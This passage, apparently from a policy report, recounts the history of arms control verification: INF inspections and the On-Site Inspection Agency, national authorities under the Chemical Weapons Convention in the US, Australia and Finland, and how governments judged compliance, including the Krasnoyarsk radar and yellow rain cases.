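In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 133 baseline inspections and Soviet teams 31. The Soviet Union had declared many more bases. By the end of the first treaty year, the totals were 244 and 96. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives figures for the first six years:

| Inspections to June 1994 | American | Soviet or Russian |
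|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |

The agency seems to have counted American baseline inspections by site in this table, since the 133 Soviet bases stood on 117 sites. The last row shows that by mid-1994 each side had used all 105 short-notice inspections it was entitled to by then. The treaty allowed each side 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 by 2001. Inspectors finished confirming the elimination of 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones in May 1991.

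Alongside these visits, inspectors staffed permanent posts at Votkinsk and at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Neither team could enter the plant it was watching. The American team rotated every three weeks and the Soviet team every month. Both teams waited until April 1989 for permanent housing.

Votkinsk was the more difficult post because the plant still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose canister was big enough to hide a banned SS-20. In 1990 the Americans installed an X-ray machine called Cargoscan, which had cost about $40 million to develop and build. Its designers meant it to tell the two missiles apart without revealing how the SS-25's motor was made. Soviet officials feared it would reveal more than intended, and the machine caused repeated disputes. The Soviet Union installed nothing similar in Utah and relied on visual inspection. It also sent many of its inspectors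 on ordinary Aeroflot flights, which saved money but gave the Americans more warning.

### Why hosting took as much work as visiting

Inspections were reciprocal, so the agency had to prepare for Soviet teams while it was training its own. Soviet inspectors could visit 31 American sites in six countries, five of them in Western Europe. They could land at seven airports, and American escorts had to be ready at each. The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out, but many of the missiles were on other countries' territory. Those countries' governments wanted to know how Soviet inspectors would arrive and how much they would see, and Lajoie went to Brussels in March to brief NATO.

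Senior escort officers also visited every treaty site in the United States to compare the buildings with the official diagrams. A mistake in a diagram could have looked like a violation to a Soviet inspector, and correcting it beforehand was much easier than explaining it during an inspection.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimates show that hosting could cost more than inspecting:

| Cost to the United States (millions of 1990 dollars) | Inspecting Soviet sites | Hosting Soviet inspectors |
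|---|---|---|
| Setting up the permanent post | 45–50 | 105–110 |
| Running it for a year | 10–20 | 20–30 |
| Baseline and closeout inspections | 15–25 | 10–55 |
| Short-notice inspections, per year | 1–2 | 1–10 |

A three-week shift at Votkinsk needed 30 Americans, while hosting the Soviet team in Utah needed 50 to 60. An escort had to accompany the Soviet inspectors whenever they left their quarters, interpreters had to be available at all times, and guards had to protect the inspectors as well as watch them for spying. The government also reportedly spent about $100 million on making communications near the Magna plant harder to intercept, which probably explains most of the difference in set-up costs.

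Military bases prepared for managed access in much the same way. Staff worked out what a visitor could learn from each building on the route, decided what to cover or move, and rehearsed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that altering a base and practising for inspections would cost $250,000 to $1 million. For inspections of undeclared sites under later treaties, it expected that hosts might get 24 hours' warning to cover equipment, while guards restricted traffic in and out so that nobody could remove evidence. In 1992 the agency took over a Defense Department programme that sent specialists to assess what foreign inspectors might learn at a site, including private contractors' plants.

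If escorts cover too many objects, the inspectors learn very little, and their own government will do the same to the next team it hosts. The agency's team chiefs knew this from both sides because they led inspections in the Soviet Union and also escorted Soviet teams. An officer who decided what to cover in Utah or Germany might be asking for access at a Soviet base a month later.

### Growth and merger

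In 1990 President George H. W. Bush told the agency to prepare for inspections under treaties on nuclear tests, long-range missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. Because none of these agreements had yet taken effect, the order let the agency recruit early. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the superpowers applied inspections to intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. He argues that the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones. In this case the earlier system also supplied trained people, when the team at Votkinsk took on the START I duties in January 1995.

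The On-Site Inspection Agency grew from 40 staff in February 1988 to 241 at the end of 1990, 517 a year later and more than 840 at the end of 1996 (Willford, 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*). The treaty on conventional forces in Europe caused much of the increase. It eventually had 30 parties and six official languages, and the agency's European detachment grew from 20 people to 120. START I also needed many people at once. In under four months in 1995, the agency carried out 73 baseline inspections in the former Soviet Union and escorted 36 foreign teams in the United States.

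Between November 1995 and March 1996, Eastern European teams inspected 11 American installations in Western Europe. The agency's escort work also included 71 liaison missions to cover 163 inspections of non-American sites, because inspectors might have come across American equipment at an ally's base.

Other parts of the government drew on the agency for people who spoke Russian and could organise a trip to a remote town at short notice. In early 1992 the agency sent 38 people to distribute more than 2,200 tons of food and medicine in 25 cities of the former Soviet Union. In 1994 four of its staff helped with language and logistics when the United States removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan.

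In October 1998 the Pentagon merged the agency into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency, along with the successor to the Defense Nuclear Agency, which had tried to get the inspection work ten years earlier. ACDA closed six months later. The inspectors became part of one directorate in a much larger organisation whose main concern was countering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This probably gave them some protection during gaps between treaties, since the parent agency had other work for them. But the head of American inspections no longer led a separate agency and had to compete for money within the larger one, which Daniel's task force had tried to avoid.

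### The European and Russian services

Britain, France and Germany set up military verification units at about the time of the conventional forces treaty: the Joint Arms Control Implementation Group, the Unité française de vérification and the Bundeswehr's verification centre at Geilenkirchen. Each unit draws on several armed services, inspects abroad and escorts foreign teams at home. Diplomats handle the policy, as in the United States.

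The American agency was much larger than these units, but the Europeans did much of the inspecting under the conventional forces treaty. NATO countries conducted 246 inspections in Eastern Europe during the four months to March 1996, and the United States led only 38 of them. The allies also lent each other inspectors. American teams included allied officers from the start, and more than 60 Americans joined teams led by other countries in those four months. In July 1996 the British, French, German and American services together trained more than 30 inspectors from the parties to the Bosnian war, who were about to start inspecting one another. A small country can therefore take part in inspections without a large service of its own, as long as it belongs to an alliance that shares places on its teams.

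The Soviet Union had a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its Defence Ministry manage inspections at home and abroad, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Its head, General Vladimir Medvedev, came from the strategic rocket forces, which owned the missiles the treaty was meant to destroy. The American centre of the same name belonged to the State Department and only handled messages. The Soviet arrangement was simpler because it put communications, inspections and escorts under one officer, but it gave the diplomats less control.

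### Soldiers inspect, diplomats interpret

All five countries gave inspections to their armed forces, mostly for practical reasons. Armed forces already have aircraft, linguists and officers who can be sent to Siberia at short notice. The Congressional Budget Office noted that Air Force pilots could carry inspectors on flights they needed for training anyway. An officer also knows how a missile regiment works and can probably tell when something is missing. Discipline mattered too, because a careless remark or an argument at a Soviet base could become a diplomatic incident.

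The United States kept inspection separate from treaty interpretation. GAO found that the On-Site Inspection Agency carried out the inspections, while other departments interpreted the treaty, set policy and decided whether the Soviet Union was complying. The conventional forces treaty had the same arrangement. GAO's *Conventional Arms Control* describes State, Defense and ACDA as jointly responsible for day-to-day implementation, with policy formed in a working group under the National Security Council. Congress later included a section on policy coordination for inspections in the arms control chapter of the U.S. Code.

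A dispute with Ukraine shows how this worked. START I allowed the United States to monitor a missile factory at Pavlohrad, but Ukraine said production had ended in 1992 and that monitoring had to stop by 31 May 1995. American lawyers disagreed with Ukraine's reading of the treaty. While the argument continued, the inspectors flew in 140,000 pounds of equipment and set up the post in January 1995. President Clinton then agreed to close it on the date Ukraine wanted, in return for concessions that included occasional inspections of the factory. The post took a lot of effort for less than five months of monitoring, but the agency had used an American right for as long as it lasted, and the diplomats could trade that right for concessions.

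It is risky to let an institution that is subject to inspection also run the inspections. A defence ministry may prefer gentle inspections of other countries because it wants its own sites treated the same way. It can also influence what negotiators ask for. In 1987 the United States dropped its own proposal to allow inspections almost anywhere, after Soviet officials had begun to accept the idea and American officials had considered what Soviet inspectors might see in return. The resulting INF Treaty gave neither side the right to inspect undeclared sites.

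There is little sign that the Pentagon held back on inspections once the treaty was in force. Its inspectors used their full quota of short-notice visits, and foreign teams independently checked what each army did at home. Baker finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. He counts a few possible attempts at serious violations, all of which were detected. However, much of this success was due to satellites and intelligence. Years after the last INF inspection, intelligence revealed the Russian cruise missile that led to the American accusation that ended the INF Treaty.

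Facts and interpretation were also harder to separate in practice. A team chief deciding whether to report an odd-looking canister was already making a judgement, and his superiors could act only on what he wrote down. Deputies from other departments were a partial safeguard because they could see the reports and knew how the agency was using its people.

Goodby and Koplow would go further and move the inspectors into their proposed arms control agency. This would end the conflict of interest, but the new agency would still need the Pentagon's aircraft and its permission to enter bases. ACDA depended on the Pentagon in the same way during Project Cloud Gap, until Congress ended that support. For weapons that the armed forces own, a military service with outsiders in senior posts seems the better choice. The case for a military service is much weaker when someone else owns what is being inspected.

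### What became of the skills

The inspection work shrank in stages. INF inspections ended in 2001, and the Americans left Votkinsk when START I expired in December 2009. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year but had no permanent posts. The two governments had carried out 328 inspections under it when they suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

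Conventional arms control declined as well. In 2020, the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, and Russia left a year later. Russia withdrew from the conventional forces treaty in 2023, and NATO countries then suspended it.

Escort work has survived better than inspection work. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate* lists both New START inspections and the escorting of OPCW inspectors at Defense Department sites. The escorting continues, so staff still practise managed access, but they do not learn how to lead a team at a foreign missile base or recognise an uncooperative host.

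Mayhew and colleagues warn that negotiators may lose their skills while talks are stalled. Mayhew's group ran a three-day workshop for 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers from every region of the United Nations that included an exercise in negotiating warhead verification. Inspectors are probably at greater risk, because they learn more of their skills on the job. Regular mock inspections, preferably with foreign guests, could serve the same purpose for them. Before START I took effect, the agency invited inspectors from the four former Soviet parties to watch a large rehearsal at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota.

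A government can also keep track of people qualified for inspection work. Before START I took effect, Congress found that INF inspections were already straining the supply of qualified staff. It saw a need for a database of soldiers, officials and other citizens with the right technical or language skills, and thought the On-Site Inspection Agency was best suited to run it. Such a database would be cheap, but it would become less useful as people retired.

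In 1988 Lajoie built an inspection service in five months without an existing agency, but he could recruit former Moscow attachés, officers who had commanded the missiles in question, people who had just negotiated the treaty, and linguists the armed forces had trained for other reasons. A successor could work as quickly only if the government still employed a similar group of people.

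## Reaching private companies through a national authority

A government can order a base commander to let inspectors in, but it can't order a chemical company to do so unless a law allows it, because a treaty binds only states.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the largest attempt so far to deal with this problem. Brock (2000), in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, testimony for GAO, calls it the first arms control treaty to directly affect a substantial part of American industry, more than 300 companies. Many of the chemicals involved have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how much commercial use they have. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because their equipment might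 be able to make weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* gives the limits for American plants:

| Kind of chemical | Example | Yearly amount above which a plant faces routine inspection | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 10 tonnes for most, much less for a few | 96 hours |
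| Schedule 3 | Phosphorus trichloride | 200 tonnes | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes | 24 hours |

Article VII of the convention covers how a treaty between states reaches private firms. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) explains that each member must write the treaty's prohibitions into its own law and designate or establish a national authority. This authority is the point of contact for the OPCW and other members. Governments choose where to put it and how much of the work to give it, and their choices have varied widely.

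### How American departments share the work

Under the U.S. Code's *Designation of United States National Authority*, Congress made the State Department the American national authority and had it work with an interagency group. State deals with the OPCW but has little to do with chemical companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects the companies' declarations and hosts and escorts the inspectors. The Defense and Energy Departments do the same at their own sites, including those run by contractors. A June 1999 executive order authorized Commerce to write regulations and to obtain and carry out warrants, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999).

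The process starts with a declaration. Each year a company has to work out whether its plants made, processed, used or traded more than the threshold amounts. Existing environmental reports omit some of the chemicals and cover only manufacturers, while the convention also covers companies that process or consume chemicals, so Commerce wrote new forms. It tested them on nine companies and revised its instructions after they complained about unclear definitions. Commerce checks the declarations and passes them to State, which sends them to The Hague.

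The department's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* lists 654 filings in a year. It gives a total of 675, which seems to include 21 inspections. About three-quarters of the filings concerned organic chemicals that are not on any of the convention's schedules. Some sites file more than once, so fewer than 654 companies filed.

When the OPCW chooses a plant to inspect, the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the State Department to notify the owner in writing within six hours of learning of the choice, or as soon as possible afterwards. The Commerce Department asks the company whether it consents and whether it wants help preparing. The Code lets the owner refuse "for any reason or no reason".

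If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if an affidavit shows that the plant has to report data, that the OPCW selected it properly and that the visit will stay within the convention's limits. The company normally takes no part in the hearing. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal, so refusing consent is more likely to delay a routine visit than to prevent it.

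The rule is stricter for a challenge inspection, which any member can request for any site where it suspects a violation. If the owner refuses, the US government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A foreign government's evidence might satisfy the OPCW's members but not persuade an American judge.

A few plants also have a facility agreement, a standing document that sets out how inspectors will work there. Congress expected these agreements to matter and let companies help prepare for the negotiations. In 2004 the OPCW's governing council asked the inspectorate to consider whether each Schedule 2 plant needed one, and by 2025 only two American facilities had one.

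A visit begins with a company briefing of up to three hours, which does not count toward the time limit. The inspectors then tour the site, walk the process lines and compare production records with the declaration. They also look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Before they leave, the American escorts and the company check the draft findings for mistakes, and the leaders of the two teams sign the report. The OPCW does not give a pass or fail grade.

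### Keeping business secrets

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1993 that declarations and inspections unavoidably put some trade secrets at risk, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing. The American rules leave much of this preparation to the company. The Commerce Department protects only the information the company has identified as confidential, because its escorts can't be expected to know which valve or temperature setting would be valuable to a competitor.

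Inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the convention requires it. The owner decides who takes any sample. An FBI agent accompanies every team that visits a private plant, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not join. Congress presumably wanted to assure companies that treaty inspections would not be used to search for other offences.

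Brock's team spoke to the first seven American companies that the OPCW inspected. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a locked storeroom because their labels could have revealed part of its process. Another covered labels on pipes. A third made sure every screen in its control room showed only harmless information before it let inspectors in. Some companies prepared summary sheets because the raw production data would have revealed too much. OPCW employees also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

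All seven companies believed that they had protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because seven firms are a small sample and a company might not find out for years that a competitor had learned something. But these companies had plants with Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, which face the most demanding inspections, so most other companies probably had less to worry about.

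### What a visit costs

The first seven companies each reported costs between $6,000 and $107,000. Commerce had not told them what to count. One counted briefing its executives afterwards, another counted a practice inspection, and a third counted the business it lost when it stopped production for safety reasons. Two hired outside lawyers.

By 2025, companies reported an average cost of $11,928 per inspection. The same *Supporting Statement* estimates, based partly on mock inspections held before the rules took effect, that each inspection takes 577 hours of company time. At the document's hourly rate, that would cost almost $33,000. The true average is therefore uncertain, but even the higher figure is small for a plant that makes hundreds of tonnes of chemicals a year.

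Including the FBI's share, the government spends an average of $24,731 per inspection, about twice what companies say they spend. A visit may last four or five days at a Schedule 2 plant, while two days is typical at a plant making other organic chemicals. Commerce's total cost, including three full-time employees to process declarations, is about $944,000 a year. This excludes the State Department's costs and the inspectors' pay and travel.

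In March 2025 the Commerce Department asked for public comments before renewing the paperwork, and received none. Companies would probably have commented if they found the system seriously burdensome.

### Three years without a declaration

The system was slow to start. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 and should have declared its industrial sites soon afterwards, but it did not do so until May 2000.

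| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | April 1997 | |
| Congress passes the law the treaty requires | October 1998 | 18 |
| The President divides the work among departments | June 1999 | 8 |
| Commerce publishes its regulations | December 1999 | 6 |
| The United States declares its industrial sites | May 2000 | 4 |

Smithson's *Still Rudderless* blames the first delay on neglect and political games between Congress and the White House. It says departments then argued over their place in the "pecking order" until President Clinton signed the executive order. Meanwhile, the OPCW could not inspect American chemical companies, and European companies received most of the industrial inspections. Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that in 1999 the European governments refused to accept any more inspections until the United States complied. Because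 the United States was late with its own declaration, it could not credibly object that Iran was late too.

The table suggests that dividing the work caused less of the delay than critics sometimes imply. Half of the delay came before there was a law to carry out. The argument between departments explains at most the next eight months, though a single office with a clear legal mandate could have used that time to write the regulations.

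Tucker describes another problem that arose during inspections. The inspectors had to check that a site was not producing Schedule 1 chemicals, and they wanted to look beyond the declared plant. Commerce drew the site's boundaries narrowly and insisted that inspectors name a specific concern before going further. The companies were generally willing to compromise, but Commerce officials were not. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same companies repeatedly.

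An official has to think about the precedent for every other American plant, so some stubbornness is understandable. But the companies bore the consequences of a dispute they had not started and would probably have settled. A national authority that sees itself mainly as industry's protector can give inspectors less access than industry would.

### The exemptions Congress added

Congress put three exemptions into the 1998 law:

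- The President can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.
- No sample collected in the United States can leave the country for analysis.
- A mixture counts toward a company's Schedule 3 declaration only if the chemical makes up at least 80 percent of it. American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed on 30 percent with other governments.

Tucker says the Clinton administration accepted the exemptions as part of its ratification deal with Senate leaders, in the same negotiations in which ACDA lost its independence. Smithson says the chemical industry had not asked for them. According to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology, industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had all accepted the convention's verification measures. The objections came from members of Congress who feared that secrets would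 be exposed, though those who held the secrets thought they were safe.

Critics worried most about other countries copying the exemptions. If Iran refused a challenge inspection on national security grounds, the United States could hardly object. Senator Pete Domenici argued that an exemption the government did not intend to use "merely opens the door" for others. Laboratory analysis can provide the strongest evidence of a secret weapons programme, but it is much less convincing if the accused government's own chemists do it. Some officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory instead, but Smithson pointed out that the laboratory lacked accreditation and that other members could refuse to let it in.

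Tucker reports that by 2001 India and Russia had taken steps to copy the exemptions. Beyond that, the damage is hard to measure. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first four years, so the President had no occasion to use the power of refusal. The 80 percent rule had a more immediate effect because it removed some plants from the system. Tucker suggested that President George W. Bush could promise not to use the power of refusal, which would have cost nothing and needed no vote in Congress. That power and the ban on exporting samples were still in the U.S. Code in late 2025.

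### One office in Australia

Australia passed its law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention in February 1994, ratified the convention that May and was ready well before it took effect in 1997. Its national authority is the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO). The government created the office in July 1974 for nuclear safeguards (Wong, 2024, *50 Years of Protecting Australia from Dangerous Nuclear Proliferation*). ASNO later took on the chemical convention and the nuclear test ban treaty, and now also handles safeguards for the nuclear-powered submarines that Australia plans to acquire with American and British help.

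Its Director General holds a statutory post and reports directly to the foreign minister, while the foreign ministry provides its staff and office space. This is close to the compromise that Holum preferred for the United States, and it carries the same risk that the host department will leave the office without enough resources.

The chemical weapons law, as published by the Australian Government (2016), creates criminal offences, sets up a system of permits and notifications for chemical facilities, and covers the conduct of company directors and employees. The office had to find the companies before it could regulate them. According to ASNO's *Status of CWC implementation in Australia*, it has surveyed more than 3,000 companies and organisations since 1995, and about 150 had relevant facilities. In June 2024 there were 35 declarable facilities, 27 of them making organic chemicals outside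 the schedules. The OPCW had carried out 72 inspections by then, fewer than three a year.

ASNO's Director General reports to Parliament each year, and the *Annual Report 2024-25* includes the IAEA's conclusions about Australia. The American law also requires an annual report to Congress, which names the companies that report data and gives the number of inspections.

The minister can influence the office publicly as well. In ASNO's *Statement of Expectations, February 2026* (2026), Foreign Minister Penny Wong asked the Director General to balance reducing risk against efficiency and growth, and to consider how regulation affects productivity. Eight days later, he explained how he would do so in ASNO's *Statement of Intent February 2026* (2026). Such guidance is ordinary for an Australian regulator, but it means that a statutory director can't decide alone how strict to be with companies.

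Combining several treaties in one office makes good use of a small staff. Accounting for uranium and for chemicals requires similar records, and the office can keep experienced people busy when one treaty needs little attention. But a large project can take staff time away from other work. Five of the eight chapters on domestic work in the 2024–25 report deal with nuclear matters and only one with chemical weapons. The submarines will probably increase the imbalance.

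### A university institute in Finland

Finland's national authority is VERIFIN, a chemistry institute at the University of Helsinki. It grew out of a Finnish research project that began in 1973 to develop ways of detecting chemical weapons, two decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention. VERIFIN is also one of the OPCW's designated laboratories, which analyse samples from inspections. The OPCW regularly tests these laboratories by sending them samples without telling them the contents.

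The arrangement keeps technical knowledge and treaty work in the same institute. Staff who read a company's declaration can ask colleagues whether the chemistry makes sense, and the laboratory gives scientists a reason to stay when there are few declarations to process. The institute also has permanent duties that don't depend on the next negotiation, so it avoids the problem that ended so many verification research programmes.

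But a university can't search a factory or prosecute its owner, so ministries and the police have to make companies comply. VERIFIN would presumably also have to stay out of any dispute over a sample from Finland. The model seems best suited to a country with a small chemical industry and a government that trusts its scientists with a diplomatic task.

### One office or several

A single office gives companies one set of forms and one official to call, and leaves the government no excuse for missing a deadline. Britain has a similar arrangement. Under a single Act, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero can require companies and universities to provide information and admit OPCW inspectors, and it licenses anyone who wants to make or possess the most toxic chemicals.

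The American system has advantages too. Commerce already knew many of the companies, and Defense could protect its own secrets without first explaining them to a civilian regulator. The United States also has far more plants than Australia, so some specialisation makes sense. Australia started faster, but probably more because its government passed the law before ratifying than because it put the staff in a single office, so its faster start does not prove that a single office is better.

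A large country could reasonably let several departments handle their own sites if the founding law names a lead department and sets a deadline for the others to deliver their data. The American law named the State Department as the national authority but left the President to decide who would regulate industry.

### Consent before compulsion

American chemical companies supported the convention early. Smithson recounts that their main trade association helped design the verification rules and repeatedly told Congress that the reporting and inspections were "reasonable and acceptable". The companies also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join and comply, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, and members that break its rules can also face restrictions.

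This support made the system cheaper and less hostile. Companies that had helped write the rules had less reason to demand a warrant, and the trial with nine firms exposed confusing forms before hundreds of firms had to use them. But industry support could not replace legal compulsion. About 95 percent of the organisations that Australia surveyed had nothing to declare, and a company that does not know whether a treaty covers it is unlikely to volunteer. A government also needs a way to deal with companies that know they are covered but do not want to declare it.

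One industry's support for inspections does not carry over to another. In 2000, when negotiators were discussing inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, American drug companies raised many of the fears that chemical companies had raised earlier. Brock thought the chemical inspections gave some reassurance about publicity but much less about secrets, because a competitor might gain an advantage from a single sample of a drug. The negotiators had not yet decided how much access inspectors would have, so neither GAO nor the companies could judge the risk. To get an industry's consent, a government has to be able to say what inspectors will see, and this requires trials at real plants while the rules can still change.

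## Deciding who judges compliance

After inspectors and national authorities supply evidence, government officials must establish what happened, decide whether it breaks the agreement and choose a response. The first task needs analysts who know missiles or chemistry, the second needs lawyers who know the treaty, and the third needs political leaders who can weigh a violation against everything else they want from the other country.

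Governments often let the response they want influence their judgment of whether a treaty has been violated. An official who wants to avoid a confrontation has a reason to find the evidence weak, and one who wants to leave the treaty has a reason to find it strong.

### Who has judged in Washington

American intelligence agencies have nearly always supplied the facts, and presidents have chosen the response to serious violations. At different times, different parts of the government have judged whether the facts amounted to a violation.

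| Period | What happened? | Was it a breach? | What should the government do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1977 | Intelligence agencies | Verification Panel, chaired by Kissinger | The President and Kissinger |
| 1984–1999 | Intelligence agencies | ACDA drafted the findings, and departments argued over them in the interagency process | The President, advised by State and Defense |
| Since 1999 | Intelligence agencies | State's verification bureau, then the merged bureaus that replaced it | The President, advised by State and Defense |

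Kissinger set up the Verification Panel in 1969, with senior officials from State, Defense, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and ACDA. Before the missile talks with Moscow began, its staff studied the main weapons one at a time, asking how well the United States could monitor a limit on each and how much the Soviet Union could gain by cheating before anyone noticed. This was good preparation, but the panel soon drew up the negotiating options too, and after the 1972 deal it dealt with suspected violations. This meant that Kissinger, who had closed the deal himself, chaired the committee that decided whether Moscow was keeping it.

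In 1975 Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the Navy, accused Kissinger of keeping evidence of Soviet violations from the President. Kissinger denied it. Three years later, under another president, the State Department told the Senate that in every case the United States had raised, the activity had stopped or new information had removed the concern. Kissinger's private handling of disputes may have worked quite well. But only a small group could check, and the suspicion of a cover-up damaged support for later treaties.

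### The annual compliance report

Regular public reports began in 1984. ACDA prepared the early ones, which covered only the Soviet Union, according to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a history by the official then running the State Department's arms control bureaus. Congress later required reports on all countries and all arms control agreements the United States belongs to.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the President must send the report to Congress by 15 April each year. The Secretary of State prepares it and needs the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, but only has to consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before the 1999 merger, the ACDA director prepared the report and only had to consult the head of intelligence. The merger therefore moved the drafting to a department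 with an interest in protecting its relations with the accused countries, but it also gave the head of intelligence a veto.

Congress added several protections against a report that comes late or leaves something out:

- If the President misses the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send a separate assessment of other countries by 15 June.
- A significant issue has to stay in the report every year until someone resolves it.
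- The classified annexes must summarise what the intelligence agencies themselves concluded, so that members of Congress can compare this with State's finding.
- A Secretary of Defense who thinks the report has missed a serious case can take it to the President. The President must then have State arrange an interagency review, and Congress gets the result within 60 days, under a 2014 law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*.

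The law separates the decisions less strictly. For each disputed case, it requires the same document to describe the issue, assess the damage to American security and recommend a response.

The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, uses four main terms to show how sure the government is of its finding and whether the promise in question was legally binding.

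| Term | Meaning | Example from the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, or non-compliance | The United States has determined that a state broke a binding obligation | Russia's biological weapons programme |
| Compliance concern | A state may have broken a binding obligation, but the facts or the law are uncertain | China's military research on toxins |
| Non-adherence | A state broke a political promise | North Korea's promises at the 2018 Singapore summit |
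| Adherence concern | A state may have broken a political promise | Chinese and Russian pledges not to test nuclear weapons |

These terms are clear about the law but vague about probability, since a "concern" can be anything from mild suspicion to near certainty. The reports of the 1980s used finer grades, such as "likely" and "almost certainly" a violation. The State Department partly separates the decisions by putting each country's finding, conduct, analysis and next steps under separate headings. It also publishes negative results, such as its finding that the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the NPT.

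The department also judges its own government's compliance, and found that the United States had met all its obligations in 2024. The Defense Department runs the groups that review its own programmes. Other countries can raise objections and congressional committees can ask questions, but no independent body checks the findings.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. Negotiators wanted to stop radars deep inside a country from guiding a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across most of Siberia. Moscow said it was a satellite-tracking radar, which the treaty allowed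 anywhere.

The 1984 compliance report called the radar almost certainly a violation, and the next year's report dropped the "almost certainly". Pentagon officials argued that the radar might be part of a nationwide defence, and wanted the President to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending or leaving the treaty. The State Department resisted that declaration, and CIA analysts thought the radar was mainly for early warning. In 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress tour the unfinished building. The members doubted that it was suitable for guiding interceptors, and argued that it would not break the treaty until it was working.

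The administration stood by its finding and stayed in the treaty. In a message that Ford quotes, it told Moscow that it would be "impossible to conclude any future agreements" on strategic weapons and missile defence until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was "a clear violation". According to the 1991 report, the Soviet Union had begun dismantling it.

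The finding was right because it depended on the radar's location and the direction it faced, which anyone with a photograph and the treaty could check. The Pentagon's theory about the radar's purpose had much weaker support. Soviet planners seem to have chosen the site largely because building in the far north would have cost more. If the government had treated the theory as part of the finding, it might have abandoned the treaty over a radar that Moscow was eventually willing to tear down.

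### Yellow rain

In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees, many of them from the Hmong minority in Laos, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, followed by illness and death. An American university laboratory had found the toxins on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Using such weapons would clearly have broken international agreements, so the case depended entirely on the facts.

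The State Department and the CIA promoted the accusation, and most of the resistance came from outside the government. Scientists who examined the yellow spots found large amounts of pollen in them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large numbers to defecate. In 1984, the two were caught in a shower of bee droppings in Thailand.

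Government laboratories also failed to confirm the accusation. The British chemical defence laboratory at Porton Down and the US Army's chemical laboratory tested dozens of samples without finding the toxins. A joint State and Defense team in Bangkok re-interviewed refugees and could not confirm the stories of attacks. The public learned most of this only later. The 1987 article *Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses*, by Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson, drew on newly released documents.

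The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, and some researchers still believe that attacks took place. But a leaf and some unconfirmed interviews were far too little evidence for a Secretary of State to announce a violation. The Army's negative results should have led to a public correction, or at least to a weaker finding.

The toxin accusation probably also weakened a better-founded one. The 1984 compliance report charged the Soviet Union, in a single passage, with running an offensive biological weapons programme and with helping to use toxins. A sceptical reader who had heard the bee explanation for the alleged toxin attacks had little reason to believe either charge, but the weapons programme was real, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

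Outside scientists make mistakes too. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for a deadly anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, while American intelligence blamed a military laboratory. In the 1980s Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and in 1994 published strong evidence that American intelligence had been right. His mistake did less damage than Haig's because he was not speaking for a government and could correct himself.

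### How large were the Soviet tests?

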